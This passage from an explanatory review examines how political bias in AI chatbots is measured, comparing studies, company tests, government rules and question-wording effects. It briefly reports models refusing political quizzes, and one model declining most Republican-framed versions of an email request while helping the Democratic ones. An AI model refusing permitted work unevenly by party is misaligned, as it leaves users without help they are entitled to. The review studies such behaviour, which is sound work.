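*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), the Swedish study mentioned earlier, used IssueBench's method with issues from a different source. It took 97 propositions from three Swedish voting guides, and the researchers added ten of their own. The 97 cover eight policy areas, from migration to welfare, and come with the positions of all eight parties in parliament. One entry on the full list, "How does AI affect society?", is a question rather than a proposition.

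The team picked 77 IssueBench templates that suited political writing and translated them into Swedish. With three framings, the templates produced 24,717 prompts for each of six models, or 148,302 in total. The team collected the models' texts in July and August 2026, shortly before the September election. About 1.3% were blank, nearly all from DeepSeek. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the rest into the same six categories.

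The researchers scored each text from -2 (only against) to +2 (only in favour) and averaged the scores for each proposition. They coded the parties as -2, -1, +1 or +2, and measured the average distance between each model and each party:

| Model | Propositions with a majority in favour | Propositions with a neutral majority | Distance to Left Party | Distance to Social Democrats | Distance to Moderates (centre-right) | Distance to Sweden Democrats (nationalist right) |
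|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT (latest chat model) | 7 | 77 | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but sometimes by less than 0.01. Eight parties make 28 pairs, and with that many comparisons, one or two differences can easily look significant by chance. The researchers therefore used the Holm correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/28, or about 0.002, before any difference counts as significant. With this correction, no difference between parties was significant for any model.

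This does not show that the models are neutral between the parties. Grok was 0.43 closer to the Moderates than to the Left Party, and even that gap failed the test. The scale also makes the parties hard to tell apart because no party can score 0. A model that wrote only balanced texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and all the distances in the study fall within that range. It would look closest to the party with the mildest positions.

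Grok differed most from the other five models on migration, crime and gender. It scored +1.22 on making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged -0.03. It also wrote more favourably about deporting people with dual citizenship and sending children to prison. Grok scored -0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the others averaged +0.83.

The scores on gender also show a problem with the prompts. The other five models averaged +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although repeal points in the opposite political direction from a third legal gender. This is probably because the "neutral" prompts were often not neutral. One was to write an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", and a model that follows this prompt will argue for the euro. No model had a majority against any proposition, even though the list includes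 leaving the EU and leaving NATO. Bruinsma and colleagues acknowledge that the wording and choice of propositions may have contributed to this.

If the prompts push every model toward agreement, parties that agree with more of the propositions will look closer to the models. Grok's differences from the other models are more trustworthy than the party distances, because all six models received the same prompts and Grok moved in a conservative direction on both gender propositions.

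### Why the conclusions differ

The two studies share a method and one author, but one found a clear partisan lean and the other did not. They differ in several ways at once:

| | IssueBench's partisan comparison | Swedish study |
|---|---|---|
| Issues compared with parties | 20 | 97 |
| Source of issues | User prompts that matched iSideWith questions | Three voting guides |
| Reference point | Average answers of each party's voters | Official party positions |
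| Language | English | Swedish |
| Models | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Mid-2026 |
| Neutral framing | Names a topic | Often asks for a case in favour |

The country is a plausible explanation, as Bruinsma and colleagues suggest, because Swedish politics is generally to the left of American politics on taxes and welfare.

Newer models may also be more balanced. OpenAI's model was mostly neutral on 72% of the Swedish propositions, while GPT-4o-mini was mostly neutral on 33% of the IssueBench issues. But the two tests also used different issues and languages, so this is only weak evidence of a trend. The effect of language is particularly hard to judge because, as Lim and Röttger (2026) note in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, there is little evidence on how political bias varies between languages.

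The source of the issues probably explains less than one might expect. IssueBench's issues came from users, but the 20 in the partisan comparison also had to appear on iSideWith. Both comparisons therefore used subjects that makers of political questionnaires had chosen.

The choice of reference point alone could produce much of the difference. Halving the Swedish distances puts them on roughly the same scale as IssueBench's, where they run from 0.73 to 0.96. The models are then about as far from their closest Swedish party as from Republican voters in the American comparison, mainly because the average position of many voters can be close to zero, while a party's coded position cannot. It is also easier to show which of two distant parties a model is closer to than to pick out the closest of eight.

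A tester could tell these explanations apart by giving the same current models both sets of issues, in both languages, with every issue worded as a topic. Until someone does this, the Swedish result is not good evidence that the lean found in IssueBench has gone away.

### How realistic the prompts are

IssueBench's templates come from real requests, but its pairings of template and topic often don't. For example, one template asks for "a very bad and chaotic rap", but the user who requested it probably didn't want one about the ethics of genetic engineering. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) makes a similar complaint about the framings. Hardly anyone argues that climate change is good, so a request for an essay saying so doesn't represent a real side of the debate.

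Chalkidis compared real prompts with templated ones and with ones that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote using real prompts as examples. The topics were immigration, climate change, AI adoption and three wars. Three people ranked sets of prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. They put the real prompt first 39% of the time, the AI-written one 36% and the templated one 25%.

The way the prompts were written also changed the results. On a scale from -2 to 2, GPT 5.4 mini's answers to neutral prompts were on average 0.48 points from the centre when the prompts came from templates, but only 0.07 when Claude had written them. On neutral writing tasks about climate change, the model leaned 1.56 points toward urgent action with templates and 0.06 without them. Chalkidis attributes this mainly to the phrases that fill the blank in the templates. For example, "the climate change and the appropriate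 policy response" seems to imply that a response is needed.

Most of the difference on neutral prompts came from climate change and the war in Ukraine, so other topics may be less affected. Chalkidis also wrote new phrases for the blanks, so the experiment doesn't show how much IssueBench's own wording inflates its results. And an AI asked to write an even-handed request may produce one that invites a balanced answer. Still, the gap is large enough that testers should try both kinds of prompt before attributing a lean to the model. Chalkidis argues that writing tasks mostly measure whether a model follows instructions, and that questions asking for information or an opinion reveal more about the model's own stance.

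Bruinsma told Chalmers University of Technology that his team had tested the models in isolation, whereas regular users have a chat history.

Even perfectly realistic prompts would not settle which topics belong in a test. Elections and voting made up only 4.8% of political conversations in WildChat, according to Zu, but a slanted answer about a candidate just before an election could matter more than many slanted poems about capitalism. A tester who wants to measure what users encounter should weight issues by how often they come up, which IssueBench doesn't do. To find out where a model stands in national politics, a tester needs a measure of importance instead, such as polls on which issues matter most to voters.

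What people ask chatbots about also changes quickly, so a list of topics drawn from their conversations depends on when those took place. When Chalkidis searched IssueBench's political prompts for the six topics, he found 295 about Israel and Palestine but only four about Iran's conflict with the United States and Israel, because the logs were too old. Zu found that the political share of American WildChat conversations jumped by 3.9 percentage points when the Associated Press called the 2024 election for Trump.

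### Errors in classifying stance

The classifiers that turn free text into numbers make mistakes. Röttger and colleagues checked Llama's labels against 500 texts that people had labelled before the main experiment, and against 900 that the lead author labelled afterwards. Llama chose the right category about 77% of the time in both samples. Most of its errors confused "only" with "mostly", which matters little for a lean score. It confused a text in favour with one against in only three of the 500 texts and five of the 900.

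Errors about neutrality are more serious. In the first sample, Llama labelled 39 of the 93 neutral texts as taking a side. In the second, it did so with 34 of 157, but it also labelled about as many one-sided texts as neutral, so the totals came out nearly right. A tester can correct for such errors if the error rates are known:

t = (o - f) / (s - f)

Here t is the true share of neutral texts, and o is the share that the classifier labels neutral. The rate s is the share of neutral texts that it labels correctly, and f is the share of other texts that it wrongly labels neutral. If it labels 33% of a model's texts neutral, the true share would be about 39% using the error rates from the second sample, but about 55% using those from the first. The accuracy of the correction therefore depends on how closely the checked texts resemble the ones in the test.

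Other classifiers make the opposite mistake. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three AI models on tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which opposed it. The models found opposition in only 28% to 44% of the tweets, mainly because they labelled too many as taking no side. The errors may be smaller on chatbot text, because tweets are shorter and often more ambiguous than essays. But *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.63 between the average scores of three AI judges and those of three people on 100 chatbot responses. The researchers deliberately chose these responses from the condition on which the AI judges agreed least.

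Using several judges reduces random errors but not errors the judges share. Chalkidis used three models from China, Europe and the United States, and they agreed closely, but that doesn't prove people would agree with them. The Swedish team has prepared 540 texts for two people to label but has not finished checking them, so the accuracy of its classifier is still unknown. Hand-labelling is most useful when the sample includes similar numbers of left-wing and right-wing texts on each topic, because a classifier that misses one side's arguments more often can create a lean that isn't in the texts.

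## Tests written by companies, governments and critics

The makers of opinion polls and voting guides have little at stake in how an AI model scores, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a test for a product they sell. The US government buys these products and has told suppliers what kind of bias to avoid. Newspapers and think tanks also have an interest, because a lopsided result gets more attention than a balanced one. Each group's purpose can affect the result even without cheating, because whoever writes a test chooses its topics and decides what counts as a good answer.

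### OpenAI's 500 prompts

OpenAI's October 2025 test covers 100 topics. Some, such as immigration and energy independence, come from the platforms of the major US parties, and others, such as gender roles and parenting, come from "culturally salient issues". OpenAI had limited choice over the platform topics because the parties had written the platforms. It had more freedom with the cultural issues, and it doesn't explain how it decided which ones were salient.

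Each topic has five questions: a neutral one, plus a mildly slanted one and an emotionally charged one from each side. On the border, the charged liberal question refers to "racist border militarization", while the charged conservative one calls migration an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use its military.

The mild questions on this topic don't mirror each other very well. The liberal one is about why conservatives oppose immigrants coming from the southern border, and the conservative one is about the biggest costs of an open border. A good answer to either would be mostly conservative arguments. Neither question calls for the case for admitting more people, so this pair can't show whether the model would make that case equally well.

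GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, grades the replies for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint on political grounds
- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side selectively when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

The grader then gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, both older models, and says the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero, so it is hard to say how much bias a score of 0.1 represents.

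Replies slanted to the left and replies slanted to the right both raise the score, so it doesn't measure lean either. Charged liberal prompts made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did, which is the closest thing to a directional result. This could be a bias in the models, or the liberal prompts may have been more provocative. OpenAI doesn't report checking that the two sets were equally charged.

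OpenAI also applied its method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all replies, including those about recipes and computer code, showed signs of political bias. If 4% of replies were political, which is close to the share of conversations that Zu found in two large collections, then 0.01% of all replies would be 0.25% of the political ones, which is still very low. But OpenAI doesn't give the score at which a reply counted as showing signs of bias, and this matters because even its own sample answers don't get perfect scores.

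The test leaves out replies that use web search, because search involves separate systems for finding and selecting sources. The 2025 scores therefore would not reflect a bias in which news sources a model cites. This is a large omission for elections. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now takes US voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with election officials.

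### Anthropic's 1,350 pairs

Anthropic published its own test a month later. It has 1,350 pairs, which matches one for each combination of its 150 topics and nine types of task. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes, evaluations of evidence and questions about what the model would support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two replies in a pair are similarly helpful, deep and well supported. The table shows the share of pairs that passed and whether Anthropic included the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot before a conversation starts.

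| Model | Even-handed pairs | System prompt included |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Claude's system prompt includes instructions to follow Anthropic's rules on political even-handedness, and Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change the result. GPT-5 had no such instructions, so the gap between the two models may be smaller in ordinary use. But Gemini had no system prompt and still ranked first.

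Anthropic also reports how often models refuse and how often their replies acknowledge the opposing view. Opus 4.1 acknowledged it in 46% of replies, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Anthropic first published 28% for Sonnet and corrected the figure eleven days later, which moved Sonnet from below Grok and Llama to just above them.

Because Claude graded Claude, Anthropic repeated part of the grading with other models. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs passed. Two graders who each passed 90% of the pairs at random would agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa would then be:

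(0.92 - 0.82) / (1 - 0.82) = 0.56

The AI graders agreed with each other moderately well. Anthropic says human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise, so the AI graders may have been more consistent than people, or may just have made the same mistakes as each other. The scores that Sonnet and GPT-5 gave the models had a correlation of 0.86. With only six models, one of them scoring far below the rest, a single result could account for much of the correlation.

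Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes where the graders differed on a sample of 250 prompts, with the largest gap for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply merely said the issue was complex, or one side's argument was clearly more persuasive. Claude marked these pairs as failures. Claude's stricter reading seems closer to what most people mean by equal help, but the disagreement means that Llama's 66% depends partly on the grader.

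Besides the equal weighting of topics, Anthropic lists as limits the test's focus on current US politics and its restriction to the first reply in a conversation. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) later reported that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. A list of national controversies probably covers these votes poorly, yet a model's advice may matter most there, because voters often know little about them.

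### The 99% score

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in October, reports how people use Claude for politics. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, about 5.75% of those in the United States touched on politics, but only 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. The post also contains the company's newest even-handedness scores. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all scored 99%. The site checked five Anthropic pages for the number of prompt pairs, the grader and the margin of error behind this figure, and found none of them.

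A score this high leaves little room to tell good models apart and can hide a serious fault. If Anthropic used the same 1,350 pairs, 99% means only 13 or 14 failed. A model could fail all nine pairs on abortion, pass everything else and still score 99%. Testers should publish results by topic, especially when the average is close to the maximum.

The Stochastic Parrot ran 36 pairs of its own. Two AI graders from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 35 or 36 of them and Haiku 5.5 on 34 or 35. With so few pairs, these results are compatible with true rates anywhere from 82% to 100%, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 99% figure. The site found a clearer difference in GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model. It made one request for an email to a neighbour ten times for each party, and the model declined seven of the Republican versions and one of the Democratic ones. A gap that wide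 would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but the site tested only one request this way.

### Equal help and taking sides

A model can do very well on Anthropic's test and still lean to one side. Suppose it writes equally good essays for and against a wealth tax, so it passes that pair. If it always says yes when a user asks whether the country should have a wealth tax, its lean score on that item is -1, but its even-handedness score doesn't change.

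Anthropic's test includes some questions about what the model would support, but the grader compares the quality of the two replies and doesn't record which position the model took. This follows from the company's aims for Claude, which are to avoid volunteering political opinions and to help users with most viewpoints.

Results for related models suggest the two measures can diverge in practice. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest even-handedness score, while Llama 4 Maverick had by far the lowest. Yet in the compass study by Sakhawat and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family, was further left on economics than Llama 4 Maverick. Pro and Flash may differ, so this is only suggestive.

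Some models decline to choose an answer. Brookings found that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer questions from two political quizzes, although it could easily get around the safeguards of most other chatbots. In The Stochastic Parrot's test, Sonnet 5.5 declined to answer yes or no in six of 24 replies, and Haiku 5.5 declined in seven. A refusal isn't a centrist answer, though it may be the right behaviour for a product.

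The tests can also give different results for the same piece of writing. For example, a user might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of single-payer healthcare, and the model might write one without counterarguments. OpenAI's rule against selective coverage doesn't apply, because the user asked for one side. Anthropic's test counts the essay as even-handed if the model writes an equally good one against single-payer, but also counts it as failing to acknowledge the opposing view. A tester who only looks for left-wing and right-wing arguments would record it as left-leaning.

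### Grading against house rules

Both companies measure their models against rules they wrote themselves. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The company wrote sample answers to illustrate those rules, and used the answers both to develop the grading criteria and to check the grader. It counts a refusal to engage with a political question as bias only if the Model Spec doesn't justify the refusal.

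Anthropic trains Claude to have traits similar to the ones it tests for. For example, it trains Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, and to respect traditional values as well as progressive views. A company can reasonably check whether its product follows its own rules. But a good score doesn't show that the model behaves well by the standards of someone who thinks a chatbot should challenge users' beliefs or openly state its opinions.

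The companies' main defence is that they have published their methods. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI. It released its prompts and grading instructions, so critics can run the test themselves or replace the topics, and it published results in which two competitors beat Claude. It also says that other measures of political bias might give quite different results. OpenAI published sample prompts and a simplified version of its grading instructions, and compared only its own models. Its post doesn't describe any check with another company's grader.

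Such openness helps outsiders find errors by rerunning the test, but it helps less with questions the company never thought to ask. Having an AI model write the questions doesn't necessarily make them neutral. The AI-written prompts in Chalkidis's experiment drew much milder answers than the templates, perhaps because the prompts were more realistic. But a company that let its own model write the test could unintentionally end up with questions that are easy for its models to answer evenly.

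### The "woke AI" order

The US government has a different purpose, to decide what its agencies may buy. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a destructive ideology. The order lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism among the concepts that DEI brings into models. It also criticizes models that change the race or sex of historical figures.

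Conservatives accuse progressives of promoting every concept on the order's list, and the order has no corresponding list of right-wing ideas. A tester who based questions on the list would be looking only for left-wing bias.

The Office of Management and Budget's later guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025), sets out how agencies should apply the order's two principles: truth-seeking, which covers accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. The memo is broader than the order, which forbids manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". The memo's version of that sentence omits "such as DEI", and the memo doesn't name any topic as ideological or specify which questions agencies should ask.

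Vendors must provide four things at a minimum:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a document describing the model, the whole system or its training data
- resources such as tutorials for users
- a way for users to report replies that break the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask about training, system prompts, content filters and changes made to satisfy foreign governments. It can also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, and the memo gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example. There is no pass mark or common set of questions, so a vendor can answer with a test it wrote itself. An agency may therefore have no way to compare results from two vendors.

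A lean score would also be imperfect evidence of a violation. The neutrality principle bars developers from "intentionally" building partisan judgements into a model, except for judgements that the user asks for or can readily see. A model that picked up a left lean from its training data by accident might score badly without breaking this rule. The test might also miss a deliberate slant if the developer had applied it to only a few subjects and the questions didn't cover them.

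Many government uses don't involve political opinions. Lawfare gives the example of the Food and Drug Administration, which is reportedly using a language model to help review clinical protocols. The budget office acknowledges in a footnote that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In a letter on acquisitions that May, the Department of Energy (2026) described both principles as mandatory in all new solicitations and orders for language models. Agencies should also add the principles to existing contracts where feasible, and can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

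When Anthropic published its test, Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused the company of pushing liberal ideology. Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, so the order can't have been the original reason for its work, but a good score had become commercially useful.

### The Manhattan Institute report

In January 2025 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* by David Rozado, whose work with 15 political quizzes came up earlier. The report combines four methods. Rozado compared AI models' vocabulary with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress, rated the slant of the models' policy recommendations, measured how warmly they wrote about politicians and other public figures, and gave them political orientation tests. He found that most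 of the models leaned left.

Combined methods like these are less likely to share the same faults than a longer list of quizzes. Comparing a model's vocabulary with that of members of Congress also gives the author less influence over the result, since the members chose their own words. But the author still has to decide which public figures and policy areas to include and how to weight the four results. Vocabulary is also an uncertain guide to opinion. A model might use the same terms as Democrats because academics and journalists use them too.

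In an October 2025 statement, Anthropic pointed out that Rozado's report had found Claude 3.5 Sonnet less biased than most other major providers' models. One would not expect that result if the think tank had simply wanted to embarrass Anthropic, which the White House was criticising. Anthropic had its own reason to cite the finding, just as a critic would have a reason to cite the overall left lean the report found.

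### The Washington Post test

Schaul, the reporter behind the Washington Post test of June 2026, used questions that researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth had developed for their study of how Americans perceive slant in AI replies, instead of writing his own. Using existing questions made it harder for the newspaper to pick ones that would produce a good story. The Post disclosed that it has a content partnership with OpenAI, whose model received the most lopsided result.

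The questions cover subjects such as the death penalty, healthcare, taxes on the wealthy, the electoral college and Citizens United, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate election spending. A reporter marked each reply as containing left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Post then asked every question five times and used a small OpenAI model to classify the replies. Its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases. The results hardly changed between runs, so random variation in the replies is unlikely to explain them.

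The choice of questions had more influence. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for their resources. Gemini gave arguments on both sides, and no other model gave one in favour. A test that treats two-sided answers as ideal would therefore score Gemini highest on this question for making a case for wars of conquest. This ideal also differs from public opinion. For example, GPT-5.5 endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy, and a majority of Americans have supported a wealth tax in polls. But it also argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support.

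A test published a month earlier reached a different conclusion about Grok. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mainly leaned right. In the Post's test, even Grok gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones. The results may differ because Forum AI asked about news and the Post asked about policy, and the two tests may also have used different versions of Grok.

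Forum AI's headline finding was that 90% of answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". This is weak evidence of political lean, because an answer could fail for citing a poor source without favouring anyone. The study does suggest that OpenAI's decision to leave out web search mattered, because all four chatbots routinely relied on foreign state-owned media, a fault that a test without search can't detect.

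### Two results for ChatGPT

OpenAI describes its models as close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions, while the Post found that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its replies. The tests differed as follows:

| | OpenAI | Schaul |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | June 2026 |
| Newest model tested | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
| Questions | About 500, in five slants | An academic set of policy questions |
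| Conditions | Meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT use | 30 words, no first person, outside the ChatGPT app |
| Scorer | GPT-5 thinking | A reporter |
| What the score measures | Severity of five kinds of bias | Which side's arguments appear |

Differences in how OpenAI and the Post define bias can't explain the whole gap. A reply that endorses abolishing the electoral college and gives no opposing argument would count as selective coverage under OpenAI's criteria, since the question didn't ask for one side. OpenAI's grader might rate such a reply as mildly biased, where the Post simply counts it as left-leaning, but the grader shouldn't rate it as objective.

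The 30-word limit probably affected the results, because a model that would normally give both sides over several paragraphs may keep only its first point when it has to be brief. Schaul's instructions also told the models not to write in the first person, which may have made it harder for them to answer with a statement like "I don't take sides." But Gemini nearly always included both sides under the same rules, so the limit didn't force one-sided answers. It may have shown which arguments GPT-5.5 prioritizes.

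The number of questions is a smaller problem. If the Post used all 30 questions in the academic set, GPT-5.5 gave wholly left-leaning replies to 24 of them, or 80%. Treating the 30 as a random sample of similar questions gives a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90% for that share. Even 63% would be a large lean, although the questions weren't a random sample of everything people ask about politics.

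OpenAI told the Post that it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google couldn't reproduce the few one-sided replies from Gemini. The Post published its code, so an independent researcher could resolve much of the disagreement by asking ChatGPT the same questions with and without the word limit and scoring the replies under both sets of criteria. Until then, the Post's result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 leans left when it has to answer policy questions briefly. OpenAI's result is better evidence about longer replies, but it comes from an older model and from the company that sells it.

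### Interests beyond left and right

AI companies also have political interests that a left-right test could miss. Urfi (2026), in *Választási információkat nyújt az amerikaiaknak a Claude* on the Hungarian news site 444, cites a New York Times analysis of the midterm campaign, which found that OpenAI and Anthropic had put $55.7 million into advertising and voter outreach by late September. The two companies supported candidates in both parties who shared their aims, and were competing over the direction of federal AI regulation.

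A model that favoured its maker's position on AI regulation might not look left-wing or right-wing, because the companies have allies in both parties, so it could pass a test made of Democratic and Republican pairs. An outside tester can check for this bias by adding pairs of requests for and against regulation, on subjects such as legal liability for AI companies and state AI laws. Giving the same pairs to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would show whether each argues more persuasively for the policy its maker is paying to promote.

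## Wording each question

Two testers can choose the same topics and still report different scores because they word their questions differently. On British military aid to Ukraine, one tester might ask whether the UK should help "the Ukrainian government" respond to "Russia's unprovoked invasion", while another might ask whether it should help "the Kiev regime" respond to "Russia's special military operation". A model may answer the two questions differently even though both are about the same policy.

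### Loaded terms and built-in assumptions

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) put pairs like this to ten models, covering ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The models answered either on a five-point scale or in up to 50 words. Three of the ten then scored the written answers without knowing which model had written them. Answers to the two versions differed by 0.74 points on average, moving toward the side whose vocabulary the question used. That equals 0.37 on the S scale, which runs from -1 to 1, so it could easily turn a mild left lean into a mild right one.

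The seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, switched sides on 16.9% of the pairs, and the three closed models switched on 4.2%. In the multiple-choice version, the closed models ranged from less than 1% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 20.9% for GPT-6 Luna. The average effect also varied by topic, from 0.28 points for immigration to 1.10 for the war in Gaza. A tester therefore can't apply one standard correction for loaded terms.

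These terms differ somewhat in meaning. "Unprovoked" is a claim about how the war began, so a model that reacts to it is partly reacting to different content. A question can also assume a whole argument, as in "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" Premises like this moved answers by 1.14 points on average. But a model that explains how immigration might lower wages may only be answering the question, much as the models in the Swedish study argued for the euro when the prompt asked them to.

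Adding a reason to an item can have a similar effect. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested how far models change their stance when a prompt includes arguments. Given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law every time. When the prompt also included a single argument in favour, it opposed the law only 6.7% of the time. A statement such as "taxes on the rich should rise because inequality harms growth" therefore tests a model's response to the argument as well as to the policy.

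### Experiments on users of a voting guide

Survey researchers have studied question wording for much longer than AI researchers have. In the early 1940s, a researcher named Rugg asked half of a sample whether to forbid public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether to allow them. In the first group, 54% would forbid the speeches, while in the second, 75% would not allow them. The two answers have the same practical result, but "forbid" sounds harsher, which may make people reluctant to agree with it.

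*Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a real voting guide before the 2014 council election in the Dutch city of Utrecht. The website randomly gave visitors different versions of the guide's 30 statements. Six statements used either a positive verb or its opposite, such as allowing or banning the most polluting cars in the city centre. Another ten appeared with or without a word such as "not".

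The experiment also varied the heading above 17 statements. For example, a proposal to raise parking charges appeared under either "Nature and environment", which the researchers considered a left-wing heading, or "Transportation", which they considered right-wing. van de Pol (2016), in *Voting wiser*, compared the two kinds of heading directly. The average effects were all small:

| Change in wording | Statements | Users | Average shift on a five-point scale |
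|---|---|---|---|
| Negative verb instead of positive | 6 | 31,112 | 0.05 toward favouring the thing in question |
| Adding a word such as "not" | 10 | 31,112 | 0.02 toward favouring the thing in question |
| Right-wing heading instead of left-wing | 17 | 21,981 | 0.01 to the right |

Holleman and colleagues report effect sizes (Cohen's d, a difference divided by a standard deviation) of 0.13 for negative verbs and 0.05 for words like "not". They divided by the variation between statements, which is only a small part of the total variation in the answers. If they had used the total variation, the effect size for negative verbs would be about 0.04.

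Effects on individual statements can be larger than the averages, in either direction. Holleman and colleagues estimate that for 80% of statements, the effect of a negative verb lies between -0.59 and +0.69 points. These effects may largely cancel out over a long list, but they can matter a great deal in a short list or in a result for a single issue. The effect also varied between groups of users, with an effect size of 0.39 among those with the least education and interest in politics and 0.06 among those with the most.

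For headings, the largest difference on any statement was 0.085 points, and only five of the 17 differences were statistically significant. Kamoen, van de Pol and colleagues (2019), in *Issue framing in online voting advice applications*, later added a comparison with users who saw no headings. Both kinds of heading moved users with less political sophistication to the left. The researchers suggest that the heading "Finance", for example, may have made some people think of poor families' finances instead of the city's budget. But the version without headings differed from the others in other ways too, so the direct comparison of left-wing and right-wing headings is more reliable.

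The shifts in Utrecht were far smaller than those Macmillan-Scott's team found in models, but the changes in wording were also much milder. Van de Pol expects the wording of a statement to matter more than its heading, because any one- or two-line summary of an issue has to emphasise something.

Some models also handle negation badly. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, each with a proposal that someone "should" or "should not" do something. Four small open-weight models agreed with the "should" version 24% of the time and the "should not" version about 23% of the time, almost as if the word "not" were missing. Most commercial models were more stable, but agreement between the models fell from 73% to 59% when the researchers added "not". The dilemmas were moral rather than party political, but the results still give testers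 good reason to avoid "not" where a plain verb will do.

### Change, cost and principle

A statement can propose a change or defend current policy. Kamoen and colleagues give the example of a guide that can say a Dutch nuclear power station should close or should stay open. If a model generally prefers to leave things as they are, its score will depend on which side supports the changes the statements propose. The model will look right-wing if they propose higher minimum wages and stricter environmental rules, and left-wing if they propose tax cuts and weaker unions.

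Reversing each statement doesn't solve this problem, because a cautious model will agree with "keep the power station open" and disagree with "close it". Those answers are consistent, but they may reflect caution rather than ideology. The tester can reduce the problem by including about as many changes that the left wants as changes that the right wants.

It also matters whether a question states a general principle or a concrete measure. Most people can agree that government should help the poor, but they are less likely to agree on how much to spend and who should pay. In Utrecht, users rated extra money for children with language difficulties about 3.7 out of 5 on average, in a statement that mentioned no tax increase. They rated spending more on poverty "even if taxes should be increased for this" about 3.0. The topics differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning a cost.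 But a tester who wants to know which policies a model supports should name the measure and its main cost. Otherwise, agreement with a widely shared aim may look like support for one party's programme.

### Acquiescence and reversed statements

In surveys of people, the estimated size of acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement, is around 10%, according to Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. A tester can separate it from a model's position by asking about both a statement and its reverse. Let a be the model's agreement with the statement and b its agreement with the reverse, each from -1 to 1. If acquiescence adds the same amount to both answers, then:

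position = (a - b) / 2

acquiescence = (a + b) / 2

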